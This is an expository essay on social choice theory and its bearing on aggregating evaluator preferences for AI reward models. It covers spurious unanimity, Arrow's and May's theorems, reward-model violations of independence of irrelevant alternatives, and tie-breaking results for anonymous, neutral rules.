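Unanimous support for a voting rule can also be spurious. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups back a two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it.

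Mongin argues that a group needs reasons for what it does, and that its members' preference for something is not itself a reason. The reasons must come from whatever led the members to prefer it. In a spurious case those reasons conflict, so they give the group no basis for acting. Mongin concludes that the agreement does not support the bridge and that the conflict does not count against it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they do not say that society should stop it.

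A defender of unanimity can answer that everyone consented, and that overruling them imposes the designer's own forecast. Mongin would say that this appeals to a different principle, democratic sovereignty, which concerns what people *decide* rather than what they prefer. The distinction seems important for training data, because crowdworkers who separately click on the better of two answers have not made a decision together. A citizens' assembly that debates a constitution and adopts it unanimously has made one, and a developer would need a very good reason to ignore it.

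### Why a group can't respect every such agreement

Spurious unanimity also causes a formal problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from its members' values, then picks the option with the highest expected value. They require the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only procedures that copy one member's beliefs meet both requirements.

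Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, required only that the group maximize expected value, as its members do, and satisfy a Pareto condition. Suppose the members agree about at least something, but no member's beliefs or values can be written as a mixture of the others'. Then weak Pareto leads to some form of dictatorship, and no rule satisfies strong Pareto except in special cases such as identical beliefs.

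The two evaluators in the table show why. Write $u_i(s)$ and $u_i(t)$ for what an act is worth to evaluator $i$ in each state. With a rich enough set of acts, unanimity forces the group to value each act by a weighted sum of the two expected values (a relative of Harsanyi's theorem about adding up individual utilities):

$$V = c_1\big[0.9\,u_1(s) + 0.1\,u_1(t)\big] + c_2\big[0.1\,u_2(s) + 0.9\,u_2(t)\big].$$

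A group with one belief $q$ about $s$, and with values $w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$, would instead compute

$$V = q\big[w_1u_1(s) + w_2u_2(s)\big] + (1-q)\big[w_1u_1(t) + w_2u_2(t)\big].$$

The two formulas match only when $q = 0.9$ if evaluator 1 has any weight, and only when $q = 0.1$ if evaluator 2 has any weight. Since $q$ can't be both, the group has to ignore one of the evaluators.

Letting the group be vague about probabilities is of limited help. An earlier result shows that when each person considers a whole set of probabilities plausible, the group can give everyone weight only if the sets overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, and shows that everyone can have weight only if some probability is among the *most* plausible for all of them. Even a slight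 difference between two people's best guesses therefore leaves someone with no weight.

### Restricting the axiom

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler still require the group to be rational but weaken unanimity. They apply the Pareto condition only to *lotteries*, which are options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of its members' values.

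The act in the table is not a lottery, because the evaluators disagree about the probability of $s$. The group can therefore give both evaluators equal weight, put the probability of $s$ at 0.5 and reject the act. However, the theorem allows weights of zero, so it permits a dictatorship unless the designer adds further conditions.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out another weakness, called *complementary ignorance*. People may agree on a probability only because each of them lacks information the others have. In Mongin's urn, for example, both people who drew white give "even" a probability of 0.1, so a bet on it counts as a lottery, and any weighted average of their probabilities is also 0.1. The group would therefore bet on "odd" and be certain to lose.

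Multiplying probabilities, as a geometric average does, works better in the urn case. Each person gives probability zero to every combination in which their own ball is black. A geometric average preserves those zeros, so the only combination left is two white balls. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, a group that chooses rationally and updates rationally on new evidence must add up its members' values but combine their beliefs by a geometric average.

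Pivato and Tchouante doubt that one theorem should settle both what a group believes and whose interests count, since the first is a matter of evidence and the second of ethics. Their own axiom applies only to acts that depend on something like a roulette wheel, where people with very different beliefs still give nearly the same odds. It implies that the group's values are a weighted sum of its members' values, but does not constrain the group's beliefs.

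This seems the most promising repair for systems that learn from evaluators, because it separates estimation from aggregation. A developer could ask evaluators what they expect to happen if someone follows an answer and how much they would welcome that result, then apply unanimity only to the second question. Standard comparison labels combine the two judgments, so a developer who has only those labels can't tell whether an agreement is spurious.

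### Sen's liberal paradox

Unanimity can also conflict with individual rights, even when nobody is uncertain. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would next like to read it himself. If each person has the right to decide whether he himself reads, Prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", and Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so adding unanimity creates a cycle in which every outcome ranks below another. A rule that accepts all possible preferences therefore can't guarantee both pairwise unanimity and even this small amount of personal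 liberty. One way out is to discount preferences about other people's private business, since Prude and Lewd agree only because each cares about what the other reads. The designer then needs some basis other than unanimity for deciding what counts as private.

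## What do May's and Arrow's theorems allow?

With only two options, majority rule has a strong claim to be the right way to combine judgments. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that no other rule treats the evaluators alike, treats the options alike and always responds when someone changes their mind. Arrow proved that with three or more options, anonymity and unanimity conflict with a further condition that looks harmless. Reward-model training, like Borda's rule, violates that condition.

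### Two options

Let $d_i$ be 1 if evaluator $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$, −1 if they prefer $y$ to $x$, and 0 if they are indifferent. A rule $f$ turns the list $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$ into 1 ($x$ wins), −1 ($y$ wins) or 0 (a tie). Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of slides named after May's paper, gives May's four conditions:

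- *Decisiveness*: every list leads to exactly one of the three outputs.
- *Anonymity*: reordering the list leaves the output unchanged.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone reverses their preference, the output reverses too, so $f(-d_1, \dots, -d_n) = -f(d_1, \dots, d_n)$.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if $x$ wins or ties, and then one evaluator moves toward $x$, the output is a win for $x$.

Majority rule satisfies all four, and no other rule does. The proof takes three steps.

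1. By anonymity, the output depends only on how many evaluators prefer $x$, how many prefer $y$ and how many are indifferent.
2. Suppose equal numbers prefer $x$ and $y$. If everyone reverses their preference, the counts stay the same, so the output must stay the same. But neutrality reverses it. Only a tie is its own reverse, so equal counts give a tie.
3. Suppose $x$ leads by $m$ votes. Make $m$ of its supporters indifferent, which produces a tie by step 2. Now give them back their preferences one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first change makes $x$ the winner and each later one keeps it the winner. The same argument works for $y$.

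Unanimity is not on the list because majority rule satisfies it automatically. Hansen shows that all four conditions are necessary by giving, for each one, a rule that violates only that condition.

| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Majority rule, but a tied vote adopts both options at once | Decisiveness |
| Majority rule, but evaluator 1's vote counts twice | Anonymity |
| $x$ needs twice as many votes as $y$ to tie and more than that to win | Neutrality |
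| An option wins only if everyone prefers it; otherwise there is a tie | Positive responsiveness |

A designer might have good reasons to use some of these rules. If $y$ is refusing a dangerous request and $x$ is answering it, requiring a two-thirds majority for $x$ seems sensible, although it isn't neutral. Positive responsiveness lets one vote among thousands decide the result, and if labels are noisy, a designer may prefer to call such a narrow lead a tie. Under a milder condition, a winning option must remain among the winners if it gains support. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) states that if nobody is indifferent, the anonymous and neutral rules that meet this condition are quota rules, where an option needs some fixed number of votes, more than half, to win outright. With five evaluators, quotas of three, four and five all satisfy unanimity as well, so anonymity, neutrality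 and unanimity don't single out majority rule even for two options.

When a reward model scores just two responses and each evaluator gives one label, the response with more votes gets the higher reward, as under majority rule.

### Majority cycles

May thought that his theorem also covered longer lists of options, since a group's choice from many options could be built from its choices between pairs. Arrow objected, as Hansen recounts, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive, meaning that if $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ ranks above $c$. Majority choices can fail to be transitive with just three evaluators.

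| Evaluator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Evaluators 1 and 3 put A above B, evaluators 1 and 2 put B above C, and evaluators 2 and 3 put C above A. These 2 to 1 majorities form a *majority cycle*, which Condorcet discovered in the 1780s. The majority preferences don't form a consistent ranking even though each evaluator has one.

If a committee with these preferences votes on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the agenda therefore picks the outcome. The committee in the previous section that chose D, although all three members preferred B, also had a cycle in its majority preferences. A beat B, C beat A, and B would have beaten C if that vote had been held.

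Cycles need not be common. If three evaluators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or about 6%. But a rule has to return something in those cases too, and Arrow's theorem shows that the problem isn't unique to majority voting.

### Arrow's theorem

Under pairwise majority, whether A ranks above B depends only on how each evaluator ranks A against B. This property, which Borda scores lack, is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Formally, if each evaluator ranks $a$ and $b$ the same way in profiles $P$ and $P'$, then $f(P)$ and $f(P')$ must also rank $a$ and $b$ the same way.

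Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in the opening example with five evaluators. Three rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, which gives B a score of 7 and A a score of 6. If the two change their ranking to B, A, C, every evaluator still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but A's score rises to 8 and A overtakes B.

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns how a rule ranks the same options under different preferences. It is easy to confuse with the idea that removing an option shouldn't affect the order of the others. Arrow's own example, a candidate who dies after the vote, encourages this confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) objects that the example doesn't illustrate the condition, because nobody's preferences change.

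Arrow's theorem concerns rules that return a ranking, possibly with ties, for every possible profile. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of evaluators, at least two. If such a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, it has a *dictator*, an evaluator whose strict preferences always appear in the output. An anonymous rule can't have one here, because a dictator could swap ballots with someone who disagrees and the output would change. So **no rule that ranks three or more options for every profile satisfies anonymity, unanimity and independence.**

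### A proof that uses anonymity

For simplicity, we assume that evaluators submit rankings without ties. A group of evaluators *can force* $a$ above $b$ if the output ranks $a$ above $b$ whenever everyone in the group prefers $a$ to $b$ and everyone else prefers $b$ to $a$. By independence, the output's order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how each evaluator ranks those two, so one profile with these preferences where the output ranks $a$ above $b$ is enough to show that the group can force $a$ above $b$.

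The proof needs a lemma: *if a group can force one option above another, it can impose its shared preference on every pair, however the other evaluators vote.*

Suppose the group can force $a$ above $b$, and let $c$ be a third option. Take any profile in which every member prefers $a$ to $c$. Moving $b$ in the rankings can't affect how the output orders $a$ and $c$, so we can put $b$ between them for every member and above both for everyone else. The output ranks $a$ above $b$, because the group can force it, and $b$ above $c$, because everyone agrees. It therefore ranks $a$ above $c$, whatever the outsiders' views on $a$ and $c$. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) uses the simplest case, in which the members rank $a, b, c$ and everyone else ranks $b, c, a$.

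A similar argument gives the group power to put $c$ above $b$. Let the members rank $c, a, b$ and let everyone else put $a$ below the other two. The output has $c$ above $a$ by unanimity and $a$ above $b$ by the group's existing power, so it has $c$ above $b$. Repeating the two arguments extends the group's power to every pair, including $b$ above $a$. Grossi calls this a "contagion lemma".

The main argument now looks for the smallest group with any such power.

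1. By unanimity, the group of all evaluators can force any preference. So among the groups that can force some preference, there is a smallest one. Call it $G$, and suppose it can force $x$ above $y$.
2. Suppose $G$ has at least two members. Pick a third option $z$ and consider this profile:

| Evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One member of $G$ | $x, y, z$ |
| The rest of $G$ | $z, x, y$ |
| Everyone else | $y, z, x$ |

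3. All of $G$ prefer $x$ to $y$ and everyone else prefers $y$ to $x$, so the output ranks $x$ above $y$.
4. If the output also ranks $z$ above $y$, the rest of $G$ have forced this, since only they prefer $z$ to $y$. If it doesn't, then $y$ is at least level with $z$, and since $x$ is above $y$, $x$ is above $z$. Only the first member of $G$ prefers $x$ to $z$, so that member has forced it alone. In both cases a group smaller than $G$ can force a preference, which contradicts the choice of $G$.
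5. So $G$ has a single member. By the lemma, that evaluator is a dictator, and a proof of Arrow's original theorem ends here. By anonymity, every other evaluator must have the same power. But if each of them is a dictator and two of them disagree about a pair, the output has to rank each option above the other, which is impossible.

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls the splitting step "group contraction", which is the majority cycle with groups in place of individuals. Suppose five evaluators use a rule under which three can outvote two, and that groups of one, two and two hold the three rankings in the table. The three in $G$ put $x$ above $y$, so the output does too. For the output to be a ranking, either the two who prefer $z$ to $y$ must beat the other three, or the one who prefers $x$ to $z$ must beat the other four. A designer who wants to respect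 majorities can't accept either result, but independence and transitivity require one of them.

Allowing ties in the output doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the argument never assumes there are none. The conclusion can fail with infinitely many evaluators, because an infinite collection of groups may have no smallest member, and step 1 needs one. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves the theorem by a different route and shows that, even with infinitely many evaluators, unanimity and independence make the output of every profile match some evaluator's ranking. Nobody with a different ranking can change that output alone, but the evaluator it matches can differ from profile to profile. Real datasets have finitely many evaluators, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

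A designer has to give up at least one of the conditions. Dropping anonymity leaves only dictatorships, while dropping unanimity also allows a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences. The other options are to drop independence, accept an output that isn't fully transitive, or assume that some profiles will never occur.

### Dropping independence

Most practical rules that return a full ranking violate independence. Borda's rule is the best-known example. As a result, evaluators' opinions about C can decide whether A ranks above B. An evaluator who favors A can exploit this by dishonestly ranking B last.

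How serious this drawback is depends on how convincing independence is, and the arguments for it are surprisingly weak. Arrow later defended it on the grounds that collective judgments should rest on observable behavior, and nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The encyclopedia contrasts this defense with an example from the political theorist Gerry Mackie. Independence requires the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US election to ignore what voters thought of both Abraham Lincoln and Ralph Nader. Ignoring Lincoln seems right, but Nader was on the ballot, and his support was as observable as anyone's.

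Independence can also exclude information about fairness. In an example by the economist Mark Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how Ann and Bob each rank the current division against the one in which they swap baskets. Suppose someone proposes to give Ann one of Bob's apples and one of his oranges. Ann will be in favor and Bob against, whatever their tastes in fruit. Under independence, the rule can use only those two preferences to compare the divisions, so it can't favor one for being free of envy.

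A rule can drop independence and still limit how C affects the choice between A and B. Stanford's textbook chapter gives a weaker condition that Borda satisfies. Under this condition, the choice between A and B may depend only on how each evaluator orders the two and how many options the evaluator places between them. That number roughly indicates how much better the evaluator thinks one option is, but adding near-copies of C can increase it without changing what anyone feels about A or B.

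### Accepting intransitive ties

Arrow required ties to be transitive, as well as strict preferences. If the output ranks $a$ level with $b$ and $b$ level with $c$, it must rank $a$ level with $c$. According to the encyclopedia, Sen showed in 1969 that all of Arrow's other conditions can hold together when only strict preferences must be transitive. Sen noted, however, that few people would like the rule he found.

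Under this *Pareto-extension rule*, $a$ ranks above $b$ if at least one evaluator prefers $a$ and none prefers $b$. Every other pair is a tie. In the example with five evaluators, B ranks above C because all five prefer it. A ties with both B and C because the evaluators disagree about each pair.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that relaxing transitivity in this way always produces an *oligarchy*, a group whose members can impose any strict preference they all share, and each of whom can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. Suppose some evaluator is outside the group, and one oligarch prefers $a$ to $b$ while everyone else prefers $b$ to $a$. The oligarch's veto stops $b$ from ranking above $a$. If the oligarch swaps ballots with the outsider, all the oligarchs prefer $b$ and it does rank above $a$, so the rule isn't anonymous. Under anonymity, the group must therefore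 include everyone, and if nobody is indifferent this is the Pareto-extension rule. The economist John Weymark later studied the closely related case in which a rule may leave a contested pair unranked rather than tied.

The rule's one advantage is that transitive strict preferences are enough to protect a group from the agenda-setter. The group ends up with the same set of acceptable options however it breaks its decision into stages. But the set will usually be large, because a single dissenter is enough to tie a pair, and an evaluator who always disagreed with the others would tie every pair. In the earlier calculation, 50 evaluators with a 95% chance each of preferring the same answer were unanimous only 8% of the time, so this rule would tie the other 92% of pairs.

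Giving up more transitivity makes the rule more decisive but brings cycles back. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved that if a rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, some profile leads to a cycle through every option, so the output gives no overall ranking. Their cycles may contain ties as long as at least one step is strict. The Pareto-extension rule's output for the five evaluators is such a cycle, because B ranks above C, C ties with A, and A ties with B.

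None of this helps with reward models, because any rule that gives each option a number has fully transitive output. If $r(A) = r(B)$ and $r(A) = r(C)$, then $r(B) = r(C)$, so a reward model can't tie A with both B and C and still score B above C.

### Single-peaked preferences

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every profile. If some profiles never occur, majority rule may work perfectly well. The classic example is *single-peaked* preferences. The options lie along a line, each evaluator has a favorite point on it, and they like options less the farther these lie from that point in either direction. People who judge answers only by length might be like this:

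| Evaluator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short, medium, long |
| 2 | Long, medium, short |
| 3 | Medium, long, short |

Majorities prefer medium to long, medium to short, and long to short, so the majority preferences form a ranking. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the number of evaluators is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the favorite of the median evaluator, the one in the middle when evaluators are ordered by their favorites. It beats any longer answer because the median evaluator and everyone who wants something shorter prefer it, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, it beats any shorter answer.

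With three options, single-peakedness prevents cycles because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last. In the majority cycle, evaluator 1 ranks C last, evaluator 2 ranks A last and evaluator 3 ranks B last, so no option can be the middle one. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes that profile single-peaked.

With an even number of evaluators, majority preferences can still be intransitive. If one evaluator ranks C, A, B and the other ranks B, C, A, both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, but puts C above A. The usual remedy is to add a "phantom" evaluator with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number odd. The rule remains anonymous because the real evaluators still count equally, but the designer chooses the phantom's ranking, which favors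 some options over others.

Single-peakedness is a doubtful assumption when responses differ in several ways at once. Suppose each evaluator's reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. With one feature, such as length, there are only two possible strict rankings, one the reverse of the other, and majorities never cycle. With two features, such as length and bluntness, any three responses that don't lie on a straight line when plotted by those features can be ranked in all six possible orders, depending on the weights. If evaluators may hold any weights, every profile over those three responses is possible, so Arrow's theorem applies to them.

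Discussion may help, since the encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. Annotators who label alone can't benefit from this as a citizens' assembly could.

A different restriction is plausible when the evaluators are written principles. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way. There is then only one profile for those options, so independence, which constrains how outputs can differ between profiles, has no effect. However, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved similar theorems for a single profile in 1976. They replaced independence with the requirement that if the evaluators divide over $z$ and $w$ exactly as they do over $x$ and $y$, the output must rank $z$ against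 $w$ as it ranks $x$ against $y$. A developer can reject this requirement. If helpfulness favors one answer and harmlessness favors the other, a sensible rule could still rank the pair differently depending on whether the harmful answer contains a rude remark or a recipe for a working poison.

### Reward models and irrelevant responses

Independence would require a reward model to rank two responses using only the labels that compare them directly. Standard training violates this even in the smallest cases, such as fitting a Bradley–Terry model with freely adjustable rewards to the labels of the five evaluators from the Borda example.

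| Comparisons in the data | Fitted $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|
| A–B only | +0.41 |
| All three pairs, equally often | −0.31 |

The labels comparing A and B are the same in both rows and favor A 3–2. Adding C to the data puts B ahead, because B beats C 5–0 while A beats C only 3–2. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile with colors as the options and calls it counterintuitive that training would favor the color that loses the direct majority vote.

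The order of the fitted rewards also depends on how often each pair appears. Suppose the developer collects 15 labels on A–B, 15 on A–C and only 5 on B–C, with evaluators split in the same proportions as before. The fitted rewards of A and B are then equal. A leads if B–C makes up a smaller share of the data, and B leads if it makes up a larger share. The developer's sampling can therefore change the order without any evaluator changing their mind. Developers rarely sample evenly. Stanford's chapter notes that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs, and that this changes the voting rule that training implicitly applies. In the idealized case, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a response does well if it tends to beat a randomly drawn rival, so the rule depends on where the rivals are drawn from.

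Reward models need not satisfy independence. If no evaluator has compared two responses, independence would fix their order in advance, whatever the labels on other pairs. A reward model is useful because it scores responses that nobody has judged, and it can do that only by learning from comparisons between other responses. Letting those comparisons affect the order is legitimate in estimation, where B's 5–0 win over C is evidence of how good B is. When evaluators' values differ, the same win shows only that everyone prefers B to C, which is a poor reason to overrule the three who prefer A to B.

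A different condition from the theory of individual choice has the same name, which often causes confusion. It requires that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two responses not depend on which other responses are available. People's choices may violate this condition, but the Bradley–Terry model, extended to choices from more than two responses, always satisfies it. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), an annotator picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5. If the annotator is indifferent among informative responses, that probability should stay at 2/5 when there are three of them. The model would predict 2/11, because it keeps the odds of choosing the concise response over each informative one at 2 to 3.

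This can reverse what a reward model learns. When annotators choose among one concise response and three informative ones, the concise response gets 40% of the choices and each informative one gets 20%. The fitted model therefore gives the concise response the highest reward, although informative responses win 60% of direct comparisons. *RLHF and IIA* tested this with simulated annotators, most of whom favored responses from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3.5. Reward models trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When each query offered four responses instead, accuracy fell below 50%, and the models tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher. Because the annotators were simulated to have this kind of preference, the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it happens with real people.

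*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes impossibility results like Arrow's as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, because the possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes while developers collect data. This is a fair description of the setting, but a training method meant for any data must also handle the case where every evaluator has ranked the same three fixed responses, and Arrow's theorem applies in full to that case.

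## When do the axioms rule out a single output?

Arrow's theorem depends on independence, which most practical rules violate. Anonymity and unanimity also lead to two conflicts that don't depend on independence. One arises when a rule must name exactly one winner and treat the options alike. The other arises when small changes in the judgments must cause only small changes in the output.

### Two evaluators and a tie

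Evaluator 1 ranks three options in the order A, B, C, and evaluator 2 ranks them B, A, C. May's neutrality condition, extended to three options, requires that renaming the options on every ballot renames the output in the same way. If the names A and B are exchanged on both ballots, evaluator 1 has B, A, C and evaluator 2 has A, B, C. These are the original two ballots with the evaluators swapped.

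Suppose a rule selects A as the winner. Neutrality requires it to select B after the exchange, but anonymity requires it to still select A, because the ballots are the same. Selecting B fails for the same reason. C is the only option the exchange doesn't affect, so an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner must select C. Both evaluators rank C last, so the rule violates unanimity.

Borda scores sensibly place A and B above C in this profile, with 3 points each to C's 0, but they don't produce a single winner. With only two options, there is no C to choose instead, so an anonymous, neutral rule can't select a single winner when two evaluators disagree. May's theorem avoids the problem by allowing a tie as an output.

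### Which numbers of evaluators cause trouble

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1983 when the conflict occurs. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, state his theorem for $n$ evaluators who each rank all $m$ options without ties. A rule that names one winner and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and unanimity exists if and only if

$$\gcd(n, m!) = 1,$$

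which means that no whole number from 2 to $m$ divides $n$. With three options, $m! = 6$. Five evaluators meet the condition and six don't.

Bubboloni and Gori show the impossibility by constructing a profile. Suppose a prime $p$, no larger than the number of options $m$, divides the number of evaluators $n$. The profile uses $p$ rankings, in which $p$ of the options rotate through the top places and all other options sit below them in a fixed order. Each ranking is submitted by $n/p$ evaluators. Renaming each of the $p$ options as the next one in the rotation leaves the number of copies of each ballot unchanged, so an anonymous and neutral rule can't select any one of them as the single output. Unanimity excludes the remaining options because every evaluator ranks them below all $p$.

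For six evaluators and three options, there are two such profiles:

| $p$ | Ballots | Options whose name stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Three A, B, C; three B, A, C | C |
| 3 | Two A, B, C; two B, C, A; two C, A, B | None |

The second profile is a majority cycle. Every option can be given another option's name and the profile will still contain the same ballots, so no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner there, even if it ignores unanimity.

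Five evaluators avoid this problem because renaming the options always changes their collection of ballots. Swapping two options changes every strict ranking, so the collection could stay the same only if the evaluators formed pairs whose rankings the swap exchanges. Rotating three options would require groups of three. Five isn't divisible by two or three, so the options can be told apart in every profile. A designer can then choose any option that isn't unanimously ranked below another, provided the rule makes the matching choice in every renamed copy of the profile.

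*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives Moulin's result that, without unanimity, an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner exists for $m$ options and $n$ evaluators if and only if $m$ is not a sum of divisors of $n$ that are each greater than 1. With three options, such a rule exists unless 3 divides $n$. Two or four evaluators can therefore use one, but it must sometimes select an option that everyone ranks last.

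A rule that must return a full ranking without ties faces a stricter condition. *Symmetric majority rules* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) reports that anonymity and neutrality alone require $\gcd(n, m!) = 1$. With the two evaluators here, putting C first doesn't solve the problem, because the rule still has to rank A above B or B above A.

Only a third of the possible numbers of evaluators satisfy the condition when there are three options, and about 23% do when there are ten. The condition always fails when there are at least as many options as evaluators, because $n$ is then one of the numbers from 2 to $m$. For example, a panel of five evaluators ranking six answers can't meet it.

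Partial ballots can rule out a single output where full rankings would allow one. Suppose seven evaluators each name only their favorite among five options, and A, B and C get one vote each while D and E get two each. Rotating the names A, B and C and swapping D and E renames every option but leaves the vote counts the same, so no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner. Full rankings from seven evaluators would not cause this problem. A ballot naming only A stays the same when D and E trade names, but a full ranking changes, so another evaluator must have submitted the swapped ranking for the counts to stay the same. Xia applies a general version of this result to New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, which had 13 candidates and let voters rank up to five. With any number of voters from 85 up, no rule could have guaranteed anonymity, neutrality and a single winner.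 Comparison labels for reward models usually record even less of each evaluator's ranking.

### How rarely these profiles arise

These theorems show only that bad profiles exist. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, analyzes how likely they are, using a method borrowed from the study of algorithms. An adversary chooses the evaluators' underlying preferences, which can be correlated in any way. Independent noise then turns each preference into a reported ranking, and every possible ranking has at least some minimum probability. Xia calculates how fast the worst-case probability of a violation falls as the number of evaluators grows, for a fixed number of options.

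With three options, a rotation leaves the ballots unchanged only if equally many evaluators submit each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and equally many submit each of the other three. These conditions amount to four equations between counts. When the adversary makes all rankings equally likely, each equation holds with probability roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ evaluators, so all four hold with probability of order $1/n^2$. The chance is about 1 in 11,000 for 99 evaluators who rank at random, and about 1 in a million for 999. If the adversary can't produce any mix of rankings with this kind of symmetry, the probability falls exponentially in $n$.

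A careless tie-breaking method fails much more often than it has to. Consider this profile of five evaluators:

| Ranking | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three options have a Borda score of 5, and the majorities form a cycle. But A, B, C is the only ranking that two evaluators submitted, so the profile distinguishes between the options. Xia's method considers only rankings whose number of supporters no other ranking matches, and breaks the tie in favor of the option placed highest by the most popular of these. Most designers would use alphabetical order or the chair's vote instead. Under Xia's method A wins, and the result doesn't depend on the options' names or the evaluators' identities.

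For rules such as Borda, breaking ties by a fixed order of the options can violate neutrality, and breaking them by a fixed evaluator can violate anonymity. With $n$ evaluators, the worst-case probability of a violation shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/2}$ in either case. With Xia's method, this probability shrinks like $n^{-m!/4}$ for $m$ options, which is $n^{-1.5}$ for three options and $n^{-6}$ for four. No method achieves a faster rate when $m$ is even.

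For three options, Xia's lower bound is $n^{-2}$, which leaves a gap that isn't worth closing. A rule that improves on $n^{-1.5}$ has to name the third option in nearly all profiles that stay the same when the other two are exchanged, even when the third has the lowest Borda score. Suppose 49 evaluators submit A, B, C and 49 submit B, A, C, while one submits C, A, B and one submits C, B, A. Exchanging A and B leaves the ballots unchanged, so a rule can satisfy anonymity and neutrality here only by naming C, which 98 of the 100 evaluators rank last. Unanimity allows this because the other two evaluators rank C first, but tossing a coin between A and B is plainly better.

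In his later paper, Xia shows that any anonymous and neutral rule with ties has a tie-breaker that preserves both axioms in every profile where this is possible. His tie-breaker renames the options so that the ballot counts take a standard form, picks a tied option there and translates the choice back to the original names. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024) adds that rules of this kind are the best available under every probability distribution over profiles. But the standard form is a convention, and using a different one could lead to a different tied option while satisfying the axioms equally well. The axioms therefore guarantee that A didn't win because of its name, but they don't give the evaluators a reason for choosing A.

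We can also conclude little about small panels from the rarity results. If four annotators each pick either of two responses with probability one half, 37.5% of comparisons end in a 2–2 tie. The results don't extend to majority cycles either. Xia proves that the probability of a cycle either vanishes exponentially or, in the worst case, doesn't vanish at all. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) applies the same kind of analysis to ties under many common rules, including plurality, Borda and Copeland.

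### What each way of breaking a tie gives up

According to *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026), a method that must separate interchangeable options either leaves some ties or adds outside information. Feys proves that every reasonable method consists of a part determined by the input and an arbitrary completion. When the two evaluators rank the options A, B, C and B, A, C, the input determines that A and B belong together, separate from C, but anything that puts A above B is arbitrary.

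Letting a chair decide always allows a single winner, but it gives up anonymity. Bubboloni and Gori divide the evaluators into groups and require anonymity only within each group. A suitable rule with one winner then exists if the greatest common divisor of the group sizes shares no factor greater than 1 with $m!$. A chair is a group of one, so the condition holds for any number of evaluators and options. Two experts and three crowdworkers also meet it, but the two experts and two crowdworkers behind each MultiPref comparison do not, because both pairs can split evenly.

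Breaking ties by a fixed order of the options sacrifices neutrality. This can be reasonable if the order has a purpose, such as giving ties to the safer response, but it can also distort the reward model without anyone noticing. If a developer always awards ties to the shorter response, and a third of comparisons are tied, the reward model will learn a preference for shorter responses that no evaluator expressed.

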